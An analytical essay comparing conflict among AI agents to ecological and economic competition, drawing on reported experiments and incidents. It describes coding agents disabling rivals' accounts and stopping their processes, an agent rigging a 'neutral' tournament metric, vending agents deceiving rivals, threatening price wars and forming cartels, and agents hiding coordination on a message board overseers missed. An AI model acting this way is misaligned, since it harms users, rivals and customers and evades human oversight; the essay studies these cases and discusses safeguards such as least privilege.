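To reach a truce, an agent first had to realise that the others had contradictory instructions and weren't simply hostile. The mathematics agents that blamed a safety filter for their stopped processes couldn't have negotiated, because they didn't know they had rivals.

The agents had no messaging system, so many left notes where a rival working on the same code would find them, in text files and in the messages attached to each code change. They apologised, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had "behaved badly".

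In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents instead proposed a tournament, without anyone having suggested it to them. They would compare how well the application performed in each language and keep the winner.

The tournament was less impartial than it sounds. In Anthropic's example, the Rust agent reasoned that the group should agree on an objective criterion and that Rust would probably win. It called its own proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". It looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost and gave up the codebase.

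The choice of criterion can decide such a contest before it starts. Rust programs usually run fast and use little memory, so a performance test favours them. Go is known for compiling quickly, and TypeScript lets a team write its server and web pages in one language. A contest judged on either of those advantages could have had a different winner. Performance is a reasonable goal for a backend, but the user who asked for TypeScript may have cared more about who would maintain it.

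An agent can have good reason to enter a tournament that it expects to lose. If it has a 20% chance of winning the tournament and a 5% chance of getting its way by continuing to fight, entering makes it four times as likely to complete its task. Once it has lost, it no longer has that reason to cooperate, and it can complete its task only by breaking the agreement. Anthropic calls the tournament a "commitment device", but the truce lasted because the losers chose to respect the result, which nothing in the set-up forced them to do.

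*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), an essay for people who build systems of agents, objects that the tournament left two of the three users without what they had asked for. Someone had to be disappointed, because the backend could end up in only one language. The stronger part of the objection is that the agents decided among themselves which user would get their way, using a criterion that no user had approved.

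A truce in which the agents stop and ask for help leaves that choice to people. Anthropic's figure of 98% covers both kinds of truce, so it doesn't measure how often users kept control of the decision.

### A place for only one program

The agents were competing over which program would run as the backend. With ten times the computing power, they could have written and installed their versions faster, but they would still have disagreed about which one should stay. By the plenty test, then, the conflict wasn't due to a shortage of processor time or memory.

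Competition for space is the nearest ecological comparison. A nest hole holds one family of birds, and the server held one version of the backend. Adding nest holes ends a shortage because a bird that finds one hole occupied can use another just as good. Two more servers might have ended this conflict if each user had only wanted a working copy in a particular language, but not if each wanted the company's one live application in that language. The agents' instructions all referred to the same backend, so they couldn't switch to another one.

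The consumption test separates two kinds of harm in the experiment. An agent that replaces the original Python program with its own version is only occupying the place, as its instructions require. Any agent that arrives later finds the place taken, which is exploitation under the rule used earlier for nest holes.

Replacing a rival's finished version is harder to classify. The agent is still doing its task, but it destroys the rival's result, somewhat like a coral that kills its neighbour by growing over it. Ecologists mostly treat overgrowth as interference. Disabling accounts and stopping processes are clearly interference, because an agent could have installed its own version without doing either.

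According to one theory about firms and technologies, competitors fight over resources they can't divide. This experiment fits it better than an ordinary booking does. Most people who miss the last table at a restaurant don't fight for it, partly because the restaurant honours the first booking. The agents had no such rule, and any of them could replace the current version at any time, so arriving first gave no lasting claim. The gym's booking software had a similar weakness, since it let an agent cancel a stranger's place. Whether competitors fight may depend as much on how secure possession is as on whether the resource can be divided.

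### A conflict of goals

Anthropic discusses the experiment under the heading "Incompatible goals". In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson also describes it as a case of conflicting goals. He adds that training may make agents overeager to complete their tasks, so that increasingly subtle mistakes in their instructions lead to surprising conflicts, even among agents that are supposed to cooperate.

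On this view, ecology adds little. Two sunbirds that want the same nectar can each have some of it, but the agents wanted one program to be in three different states, so there was no quantity to share. The animal studies predict most fighting at intermediate scarcity, but nobody could make the backend more or less scarce. The number of competitors doesn't help much with prediction either. Two agents with instructions to use different languages are enough for a conflict, whereas ten agents that all had instructions to use Rust might have got in each other's way but would have had no reason to prevent one another from succeeding.

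This view seems right about the cause. As *The Agents Called a Truce* points out, the agents would have had no reason to conflict if someone had chosen a single language before the work began. It doesn't take a theory of competition to see that three agents with contradictory instructions can't all succeed.

Contradictory instructions gave the agents a reason to replace one another's code, but they don't explain the methods, since the agents could have replaced code for four hours without touching anyone's account. In the invented example with random reinstalling, agents without administrator rights would still have kept replacing each other's versions, and each version would have run for a third of the time. Limiting their rights would have removed the interference but left the disagreement unresolved. The ecological distinction helps separate these two problems, although security specialists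 commenting on the experiment recommended tighter permissions without using it.

### Objections to the design

Critics most often objected that Anthropic had created all the conditions for a conflict. *The Agents Called a Truce* points out that the researchers both assigned the contradictory tasks and granted the administrator rights. It argues that the two rarely occur together in normal use and calls the experiment closer to a stress test. Such a test can show how a conflict develops once it has begun, but the 98% figure can't be used to estimate how often conflicts occur in practice or how those conflicts end.

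Security specialists made similar points in TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*. Seemant Sehgal, who runs the security company BreachLock, called conflict "a foreseeable outcome" of giving autonomous systems competing objectives and the means to act. Kevin Surace, who runs Token, another security company, blamed a combination of intelligence, autonomy and excessive privilege. Several of those quoted work for companies with a commercial interest in such warnings, though limiting what each agent can do, as they advise, is standard practice in computer security.

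Readers on Slashdot asked why anyone would give a coding agent administrator rights on a shared machine. One argued that the result followed from the design, and another replied that many surprising results of AI tests look obvious only afterwards. The clash may have been predictable, but the second reader has a point, because the design didn't determine that one model would make peace in 98% of episodes while two others mostly wouldn't.

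High permissions may also be less unusual than the critics suggest. Another Slashdot reader, who had built a tool to confine coding agents, wrote that mainstream agents run with almost no restrictions because restrictions are inconvenient. That is one person's experience, and an agent with free use of its owner's laptop isn't the same as three agents with control of a shared server. Still, people could plausibly grant more access than a task requires because it is convenient.

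A separate problem is that the agents lacked information about each other. Jeremiah Fowler, a security researcher quoted by TechRadar, warned that two agents could cause a security incident simply because neither understands the other's intent or authority. In Anthropic's experiment, an agent could not tell at the start whether a rival was an intruder, a faulty program or a colleague with equally valid instructions. Defending the software against an intruder would have been reasonable, so some of the early hostility may reflect missing information more than a willingness to harm a known colleague.

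That excuse weakens as an episode goes on. The Mythos Preview agent that worried about "real colleagues" already suspected that its rivals had a right to be there, but still considered locking them out. Anthropic reports no comparison in which the agents knew about each other from the start, had a messaging channel or lacked administrator rights, so we can't tell how much each condition contributed.

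Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs compared the agents unfavourably with human developers, who would message a colleague. The comparison is unfair, because developers normally know who their colleagues are and have a way to contact them. Krell also said the agents didn't report their malicious actions to their operators afterwards. This can't be true of all of them, since in many of the truces the agents documented the conflict and asked for a human.

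All the agents in an episode also ran on the same model. A truce needs everyone's agreement, and it helped Mythos 5 agents that they met only other Mythos 5 agents. In the model by Niehus and colleagues, peace between retaliating bacteria similarly depended on both sides following the same kind of rule. If a Mythos 5 agent shared a server with two Opus 4.6 agents, its willingness to negotiate might only give them more time to lock it out. Anthropic acknowledges that agents in real use will have more varied backgrounds and won't all be Claude.

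Anthropic doesn't identify the real-world deployment behaviour that inspired the experiment. The conflict among its mathematics agents looks similar, but Anthropic doesn't say that their instructions contradicted each other. So there is public evidence that agents sabotage each other outside experiments, but much less that incompatible instructions are the usual cause.

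## Competing sellers: undercutting, threats and cartels

Sellers' limited resource is customers, who can be divided among competitors, unlike the single backend that the coding agents fought over. Customers also choose whom to buy from and pay more when sellers stop competing, so sellers can do things that have no clear counterpart among birds or bacteria.

### Rival vending machines

The start-up Andon Labs tests how well AI agents run a business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-player test, in which an agent manages a simulated vending machine for a year. It orders stock, negotiates with suppliers who may be dishonest, sets prices and pays daily fees. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. According to TechFeed, agents start with $500 and a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Andon Labs instructs the agents to do whatever it takes to maximise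 their bank balance.

Vending-Bench Arena puts several of these businesses in the same place, so they share customers. The agents can email one another, trade goods, send money and report a rival to the management for unfair behaviour. They know the other sellers are AI agents, but human names conceal which model runs each machine. Each agent still tries to maximise its own balance. No tool is labelled as an attack, so an agent that wants to interfere with a rival has to do it through words and trade.

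In the round of 24 July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400. Claude Opus 5 had about $7,000 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 about $3,200. On its own, Opus 5 had averaged $11,182.

### Undercutting by a cent

Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of an Arena experiment with the same three models. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15 and promised that everyone would sell out within days at a profit. When the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14.

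Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) explains that customers in the Arena almost always pick the cheapest option, so a difference of one cent matters. Suppose 300 customers each want one drink, which costs the seller $1.50. If three sellers all charge $2.15, each serves 100 customers and makes a $65 profit. If one charges $2.14 and gets all 300 customers, it makes $192 and the others make nothing.

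Winning customers with a lower price is the market counterpart of exploitation, in that rivals lose only because someone else has served the customers they needed. The plenty test gives the same result. If there had been enough customers for everyone to sell out, as Sol had promised, Sol's lower price would mainly have cost it a cent a bottle.

Sol's proposal led the other agents to set a price that Sol could easily beat, so it influenced their decisions before Sol had won any customers. Under the consumption test, the proposal is interference by deception, and the undercutting that followed is ordinary exploitation.

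### Threats, bad advice and dependence

Andon Labs also found that Opus 4.8 often threatened a price war against agents that sold below an agreed price. In one message it warned that it and a partner had "far deeper reserves" and that the other business would run out of money first. A price war is exploitation, because it consists of selling cheaply, but the threat acts on the rival directly and is meant to change its behaviour without a price war. Animals use threat displays in much the same way. Here the threat also protected high prices from a competitor that was winning customers fairly, much as sunbirds chase away birds that only want to drink nectar.

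Earlier in 2026, Opus 4.6 directed competitors to expensive suppliers and months later denied it, according to Futurism. This is interference because the misled competitors pay more for stock even if Opus 4.6 sells nothing.

Futurism also reports that Opus 4.6 exploited desperate competitors by selling them chocolate bars at a high markup. "Exploited" here has its everyday meaning, not the ecological one. The sale alone isn't interference, because a rival with an empty machine may be better off buying expensive stock than having none.

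Supplying a rival can become interference if the supplier uses the rival's dependence to control it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship", and then dictate the competitor's prices. Earlier Claude models had also used supplies as leverage over a competitor's prices in Andon Labs' tests.

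The table sorts the recorded conduct by the consumption test. Andon Labs doesn't use these classes.

| Conduct | Who is harmed | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Charging less than a rival | Rivals | Exploitation |
| Proposing a price floor in order to undercut it | Rivals | Interference |
| Threatening a price war | Rivals, and customers if prices rise | Interference |
| Steering rivals to expensive suppliers | Rivals | Interference |
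| Supplying a rival in order to control its prices | Rivals, and customers if prices rise | Interference |
| Keeping an agreement on high prices | Customers | Neither |
| Inventing rival offers to get a discount | Suppliers | Neither |
| Withholding refunds | Customers | Neither |

### Cartels

A cartel is a group of sellers that agree on prices or divide up the market instead of competing. Claude World, a fan site, reports that Opus 4.6 recruited all three rivals into a cartel. The rivals ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. They agreed to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Opus 4.8 raised its main drink prices by about 34% after joining such an agreement.

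Cartels don't fit the definition of either interference or exploitation, because the sellers stop harming one another and customers pay higher prices instead. In a sense, the harm falls on the resource the sellers were competing for. But a cartel may need interference to survive, as Opus 4.8's threats show.

In five Arena runs with Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 still finished behind both. One possible reason is that a cartel's high prices benefit sellers outside it, much as the resistant bacteria gained from other strains' attacks. If two machines charge $2.50, a third can take most of their customers by charging $2.49.

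In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. A gap at least that wide would occur about 10% of the time if the two models were equally likely to form cartels (Fisher's exact test), so the comparison is suggestive at best. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but the higher volume doesn't fully explain the gap, because a larger share of its emails were about coordination.

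The agents usually knew what they were doing. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered presenting it as "market stabilization". It refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids the conduct that is easiest to detect rather than the most harmful. When Opus 4.8 declined to collude, it seemed worried about punishment, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics.

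### A pricing game without vending machines

Anthropic tested collusion in a simpler setting, a Bertrand pricing game. Three to eight agents sold the same good, paid the same wholesale price of 10, and each tried to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so sellers keep undercutting one another until the price is close to cost.

When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers.

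Standard theory explains why repeated selling makes this possible. Suppose N sellers share a cartel profit of π per round. A seller that undercuts the rest takes nearly all of π once, after which a permanent price war leaves everyone with nothing. If each seller values the next round's profit at δ times this round's, keeping to the agreement is worth π/(N(1 − δ)) and cheating is worth π. The agreement holds if

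δ ≥ 1 − 1/N

δ must be at least 0.67 with three sellers and 0.875 with eight, so a cartel is harder to sustain with more competitors. But sellers that reset their prices every day should value tomorrow's profit almost as much as today's, so their δ should be close to 1. A public price list helps sustain a cartel because sellers can see cheating immediately. The formula also implies that a cartel should collapse if everyone knows which round is the last.

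Anthropic's result without a private channel is harder to interpret. Sellers with identical costs would also match prices if they competed fiercely, though at a price near 10. Anthropic calls the matching collusion but doesn't report how far above cost the prices were or how many games it ran. The explicit agreements are much clearer evidence of collusion.

Anthropic attributes the collusion, like the flood of job requests, to the similarity of its agents. But similarity doesn't always favour cooperation. In another Anthropic experiment, agents could talk while repeatedly playing a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

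### Raising rivals' costs

Economists call some of this conduct "raising rivals' costs." In a 1983 paper with that title, Steven Salop and David Scheffman argued that a firm can profit by making its competitors' business more expensive, for example by limiting their access to cheap supplies. The competitors then have to charge more or sell less, so the firm can raise its own price or win more customers.

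Suppose two sellers pay $1.50 a bottle for a drink, and competition has driven their retail price down to $1.50. One tricks the other into using a supplier that charges $2.00. The misled seller can't charge less than $2.00 without losing money, so the deceiver can charge $1.99, serve every customer and make 49 cents a bottle. If keeping its rival away from the cheaper supplier costs 20 cents a bottle, the deceiver still makes 29 cents. Driving the rival out with a price war would mean selling below $1.50 and losing money on every bottle until the rival gave up.

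In this example, the attack is worthwhile if it raises the price the attacker can charge by more than it raises the attacker's own costs, which is close to Brown's condition of economic defendability. Raising a rival's costs also fits the definition of interference, because the customers are still there but the rival can't serve them as profitably.

The economic account works better for the cases involving suppliers. It includes the customers, who pay 49 cents more in the example, and it explains why an attacker may want its rival to survive. Fable 5 could have profited from a dependent competitor only while that competitor kept buying from it. Ecology has no obvious equivalent, since a sunbird gains nothing if the birds it chases away stay around.

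However, Salop and Scheffman's idea covers less of the recorded conduct than interference does, because Sol's false price floor and Opus 4.8's threats influenced rivals' prices rather than their costs. Explaining cartels requires a theory of collusion, which economics also has.

### Training agents to compete

Anthropic has partly blamed its own training for the misconduct. In an explanation quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's review *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, the company says it trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting agents that try to cheat the model, then found that this "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". It removed the training for Opus 4.8.

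Andon Labs then tested Opus 4.8 and found no deception or use of supplies as leverage. The model still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors, and still threatened price wars. Anderson therefore overstates the change in writing that the lying, cartels, threats and withheld refunds "disappeared" once Anthropic dropped the training.

Opus 4.8 was also worse at business than Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. In the Arena, it kept its Coke price well above its competitors' even after sales stopped.

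Anthropic attributes the weaker results to the missing training. Andon Labs points to another likely cause, the amount of reasoning Opus 4.8 wrote. At its highest reasoning setting, it wrote about five times as much as Opus 4.7, so it had to condense its memory more than twice as often and may have forgotten more. It did much better at a lower setting, though still worse than Opus 4.7. The two models also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't show exactly how much removing the training affected the misconduct or the profits.

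Mowshowitz suspects that removing the training also made Opus 4.8 easier to manipulate through prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Anthropic confirms that Opus 4.8 resisted such attacks less well than Opus 4.7, but says that its additional safeguards close the gap in practice.

Anderson expects more competitive training to lead to more conflict and more attempts to gain power over other agents. He also doubts that developers can solve this by adding a model that penalises bad behaviour. As long as such behaviour earns high rewards, agents may learn to hide it.

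The problem seems to persist in later models. In July, Anthropic said Opus 5 was its most aligned model so far, based on its automated behavioural audit. Yet TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the model set a Vending-Bench record while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds.

How much this matters depends partly on whether the models were playing a game. Mowshowitz argues that Vending-Bench is obviously a test, and compares lying to a supplier there to lying to another player in the board game *Diplomacy*. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 sometimes cited the simulation to justify their conduct. In Masumori and Ikegami's survival world, by contrast, telling GPT-4o that it was in a simulation game made it attack less.

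### Telling agents that only one will remain

*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly how competitive framing changes behaviour. Four agents, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4, discussed a task over several rounds. One condition was an ordinary debate. In the other, the prompt described a zero-sum game with one winner and warned that the loser would be "removed from the platform".

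A separate language model scored the answers for flattery, alarmist language, exaggerated claims about the agent's own work and personal attacks. The table gives the combined score and answer quality. The combined score is higher when these behaviors are more common. Quality is the share of correct answers for the search questions and a factuality rating from 0 to 1 for the other tasks.

| Task | Competitive behaviour, ordinary debate | Competitive behaviour, elimination prompt | Quality, ordinary debate | Quality, elimination prompt |
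|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult search questions | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Research proposals | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Persuasive essays | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.50 | 0.26 |

The effect was largest where no answer was objectively correct, so agents had more to gain from how they presented their proposals. But the prompt both described the situation in alarming terms and gave the agents a new goal, since an agent could win only if the evaluator adopted its proposal. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the threat from the effect of being told to win.

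Most of the increase was not interference either. Exaggerated claims about one's own work were the most common behaviour, followed by alarmist language and then attacks on others. Self-praise competes for the evaluator's approval without trying to lower a rival's standing, as attacks do. Ma and colleagues saw clearer interference when the agents voted on the worst proposal. As agents were eliminated, the remaining ones became more likely to give opponents bad reviews to protect themselves.

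Increasing the group from four agents to ten had little effect on competitive behaviour. But the larger group added six other models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of competitor density.

A neutral judge that commented on the quality of each proposal reduced the competitive behaviour, from 1.18 to 0.71 for the persuasive essays. It also made the essays and research proposals more factual. But accuracy on the search questions fell from 0.20 to 0.10. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge made the agents converge too early and discouraged the guesses needed to find a difficult answer.

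## What the cases show together: predictions, differences and safeguards

The AI agents in these cases competed for apples, processor time, a gym class and customers. If the ecological conditions for interference apply to agents in general, they should help explain which contests led to attacks. The table compares the main cases. A resource counts as defendable if an attacker could keep for itself what the attack freed. Most of the classifications are interpretations.

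| Case | Resource | Mechanism | Defendable? | Scarcity | Competitors | Cost of attack | Retaliation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering game | Apples | Both | Yes, while the rival is out | Varied | 2 | A little picking time | Possible after a delay | More attacks when apples grew back slowly |
| Apple commons | Apples that overpicking destroys | Both | Mainly behind a single entrance | Rose with overpicking | 12 | A little picking time | Possible after a delay | Attacks restored the harvest |
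| Survival arena | Food | Both | Unclear | Enough for 3 to 12 of 16 | 16 | One action | Possible if the victim survives | Attacks were about 10% to 15% of actions |
| Job queue | Job slots | Exploitation | No | Severe | Not reported | No attack reported | None reported | 117 jobs accepted from 2.4 million requests |
| Capacity game | Places on a shared system | Exploitation | No | Room for 1 to 6 of 7 | 7 | Attack impossible | Impossible | Learning agents mostly overloaded it at low capacity |
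| Energy store | Electricity | Exploitation | No | Varied | 4 | Attack impossible | Impossible | Overuse once need exceeded refilling |
| Computing budget | Computing time | Both | Partly | Too little for all jobs | 4 to 16 | Low | Not reported | Some models stopped others' jobs, Opus 5 never did |
| Mathematics agents | Files and a rate limit | Interference | Partly | Unknown | Several | One command | Yes | Agents stopped one another and hid |
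| Computing cluster | Processor time | Interference | Not on a busy cluster | Unknown | 3 | Probably one command | None reported | Two agents lost their jobs |
| Gym waitlist | A class place | Interference | No | Class full | At least 4 | One request | None | The user moved up one place |
| Coding agents | One live backend | Mostly interference | Yes, by lockout | One place for 3 | 3 | Low | Strong | Lockouts, stalemates or truces |
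| Vending machines | Customers | Both, plus collusion | Partly | Limited | 3 or 4 | One email | Price wars and complaints | Undercutting, threats and cartels |

Neither the table nor the incident reports can show how common attacks are. Agents in the capacity game and the energy store had no way to attack, so the lack of attacks there isn't evidence for any of the conditions.

### Testing the conditions

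The apple commons best supports economic defendability, because an agent there could keep most of the apples in a region with a single entrance. The gym and cluster incidents fit less well, because most of the resources those attacks freed could go to bystanders. But the condition only requires the gain to outweigh the effort, and a single command takes so little effort that almost any gain is enough. It therefore predicts that agents with the right permissions will attack nearly all the time. Opus 5 agents never attacked in the computing-budget experiment, so the condition predicts too many attacks when attacking takes almost no effort.

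The simulations mainly supported one half of the prediction about scarcity, that attacks stop when there is plenty for everyone. The other cases don't show whether attacks also decline when a resource is extremely scarce. The results for exploitation were closer to what was expected, since overuse of the energy store grew with scarcity.

Crowding should make accidental interference more common, and an experiment by Anthropic suggests that it does. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game. Agents changed the shared code by opening pull requests, which are proposed changes that must be merged into the main version. Larger swarms merged a smaller share of their pull requests, and the share fell steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In swarms of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they closed few of them. The pull requests often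 conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

Ten agents form 45 pairs and 80 form 3,160, so two changes had far more chances to collide in the larger group. These agents had a common goal, so they resemble birds whose paths cross more than birds that fight over food. No one has tested whether agents give up deliberate attacks when they have too many rivals.

Attacks took little effort in every case of interference. This fits the prediction but doesn't test it, because none of the experiments compared these attacks with ones that took more effort.

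The cases give the least support to the prediction about retaliation. Many of the coding agents kept escalating after their rivals struck back, and retaliation may even have prolonged the fighting. The gym agent fits the prediction, since it faced no risk of retaliation from the person it removed, but one such case is weak support.

A direct test of scarcity would be fairly simple. Researchers could give the same agents the same task and permissions, set the shared quota at a tenth, half and twice what the agents need, and count the attacks. They would need about 62 runs at each level to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between attack rates of 10% and 30%. This is quite feasible, since Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model in its coding experiment.

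### Objections to the analogy

**Natural selection shapes when animals fight, but not when AI agents do.** Other processes can still favour successful behaviour in agents. The agents in Gathering, for example, learned by trial and error to attack. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe "adaptation pressures" on groups of agents that interact repeatedly. Under these pressures, strategies that extract more value tend to win, whether or not the organisations that run the agents approve of them.

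Anderson suggests a route closer to inheritance. OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face had coordinated through a hidden message board. OpenAI cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again. Anderson argues that anything that breaks up such groups favours the most persistent ones, and that accounts of the incident will almost certainly end up in the training data of future models. He doesn't expect one incident to have a large effect, but thinks repeated incidents could reinforce the behaviour.

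If this reply is right, the ecological conditions should predict behavior best for agents that have learned from competition, and worst for a model facing a contest for the first time. The results so far roughly fit this pattern, since scarcity predicted attacks better in Gathering than in the simulations with language models.

**Copies of one model fought, although relatives should show restraint.** According to a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964, natural selection favours harming a relative only if

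attacker's gain > relatedness × victim's loss

Relatedness is 1 for clones and 0.5 for full siblings. Suppose stopping another agent saves the attacker 59 minutes and delays the victim by ten hours. The attack would be worthwhile only if relatedness were below 59/600, or about 0.1, so even half-siblings should not attack each other. Yet both the mathematics agents and the coding agents attacked copies of themselves.

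The best reply is that copies of a model can have different interests. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes identical goals from symmetric ones. Two agents that each want to win the same prize have symmetric goals, but only one can win. An organism's genes are passed on when its clone reproduces, but an agent with its own task gains nothing when a copy completes a different one. The agent also may not know that its rival is a copy.

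Relatedness doesn't guarantee peace among organisms either. *Competition drives excessive recruitment in collective search* (2026), a paper on foraging groups, notes that competition between relatives reduces the benefits of relatedness. Copies also need the same things, which makes them close competitors. *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (2026) is one of the few AI papers to borrow from ecology here, citing competitive exclusion. When two of its learning agents specialise in the same conditions, they split the reward, so the weaker one does better by moving to conditions where no other agent specialises. Copies can use specialisation to avoid competing only if there is something else to specialise in, and the coding agents had just one backend.

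Similarity could also lead to restraint by another route. Hammond and colleagues describe the argument that an agent facing a near-copy should expect it to make the same choice. Suppose two agents share a quota and each can stop the other at the start. Successfully stopping the other saves 59 minutes, and being stopped costs 600. If both attack, each has an even chance of winning and loses 270.5 minutes on average. An agent that thinks its rival will make the same choice with probability s should hold back if

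270.5s > 659(1 − s)

This requires s to exceed about 71%, which might well be true of copies. But in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, similar agents all betrayed one another at once, so similarity alone evidently doesn't make models reason this way.

**Training and instructions may affect conflict among agents more than scarcity does.** The coding models ended the same conflict in very different ways, and one sentence of framing sharply cut GPT-4o's attack rate. No experiment with language models has found as clear an effect from scarcity.

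Ecologists would reply that species also differ in aggression at the same food source. The conditions in their theory concern how one species changes its behaviour when circumstances change, so the fair comparison is one model under different levels of scarcity. That reply answers the objection, but the theory is not yet very useful to operators, who would currently learn more about the risk of attacks from knowing which model the agents run on than from the size of their quota.

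Training agents to cooperate isn't a complete solution. Anderson reports that OpenAI thinks training agents to work under another agent's direction helped make them defer to their peers in the Hugging Face attack. He also warns about training that rewards each agent for its apparent contribution to a group. Agents might then claim false credit or hide their work so that others can't take credit for it. The training itself would then include competition for a scarce resource, credit.

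**Designers can change how much effort an attack takes.** A programmer can make an attack effortless or impossible by changing a permission, whereas a sunbird can't reduce the effort of chasing a rival. This arguably makes the theory more useful to designers, because it identifies what to change, although ecology might then explain little beyond how someone configured the system. In the example of two agents with one quota, a 9% risk of losing ten hours was enough to make a one-minute attack not worthwhile, so an operator who caught one attack in ten could deter an agent that took this risk into account.

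Designers also don't fully control the conditions under which agents compete. Anthropic put its mathematics agents in one directory by accident, and the makers of the gym's software overlooked a missing check. When agents belong to different organisations, no single designer controls them all. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations govern under agreed rules, and open environments with no common authority. In an open environment, an organisation can restrict its own agents but has little control over the consequences other agents face for attacking.

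### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different but overlapping goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents that should compete, such as sellers in a market, cooperate instead.

They define conflict broadly, as any outcome among agents with partly different goals that could be improved for one agent without making another worse off. Depleting a fishery therefore counts as conflict, as does a war.

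By this definition, even peaceful sharing of a quota can be conflict, though an ecologist would class it only as exploitation. In the earlier example, two agents that share one quota equally both finish after 120 minutes. If they took turns, one would finish after 60 minutes and the other still after 120. With ten agents, taking turns would cut the average finishing time from 600 minutes to 330.

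Each kind of failure that Hammond and colleagues describe can involve either interference or exploitation, because their categories are based on agents' goals, while the ecological ones are based on how harm arises. Some of these examples are invented.

| | Miscoordination | Conflict | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | One user's agents use up that user's daily credit | Fishing agents empty a lake | Agents agree to book every appointment and share them out |
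| Interference | An agent stops a teammate's process by mistake | Coding agents lock one another out | Cartel members threaten a seller that undercuts them |

The agents' goals affect how conflict can be prevented. If an agent stops a teammate's process by mistake, better communication may be enough, but communication alone can't resolve a conflict among three coding agents with contradictory instructions.

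One of Hammond and colleagues' experiments shows that agents with a common goal can obstruct each other even when no resource is scarce. They trained one model on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles and another on Indian rules, which require drivers to pull over to the opposite side. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The solution would have been a shared rule rather than more road.

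Another of their examples is harder to classify. An AI assistant could book a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, then cancel all but one when its user decides. They present this as a case of selfish incentives diverging from the common good. Under the consumption test, it goes somewhat beyond exploitation, because the assistant holds tables that nobody will use. But the obvious remedies, a deposit or a limit on bookings, are the same as for exploitation.

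### Matching safeguards to mechanisms

When agents harm one another by using up a shared resource, the main remedies are quotas, prices and more capacity. Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents that uses up its shared daily credit for an online service too early, so even agents that used little have to stop. Reid and colleagues don't expect voluntary restraint to last, because agents that hold back lose out to those that don't. They recommend pricing, quotas or rationing, with automatic brakes that slow or pause all agents when total use gets too high. The trigger should be secret so agents can't plan around it. Lee and colleagues suggest caps or priority queues for scarce appointments.

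A price can reduce a flood of requests without ending the race that causes it. Suppose N agents compete for a job slot worth V to each of them, every request costs c, and an agent's chance of getting the slot equals its share of all requests. In the standard economic model of such contests, each agent sends

V(N − 1) / (N²c)

requests. With ten agents, a slot worth $1 and a price of a tenth of a cent, each sends 90 requests. At one cent, each sends 9. If requests are free, an agent always gains by sending more, which fits the agents that polled a system 30 times a second. At either price, however, the agents together spend 90 cents on a slot worth $1. A random draw that each agent can enter once would need only ten requests.

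Operators can guard against interference by isolating agents, narrowing their permissions, making ownership visible and appointing someone to settle disputes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) includes a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents. The report finds some of the clearest agreement on least privilege, the principle that an agent should have only the permissions its current task needs. China's industry ministry, for example, advises against letting agents use administrator privileges. Several developers also isolate agents from one another. Tencent Cloud gives each agent its own operating system kernel, the core program that controls a machine, so that a failure in one agent's environment can't spread to others on the same computer.

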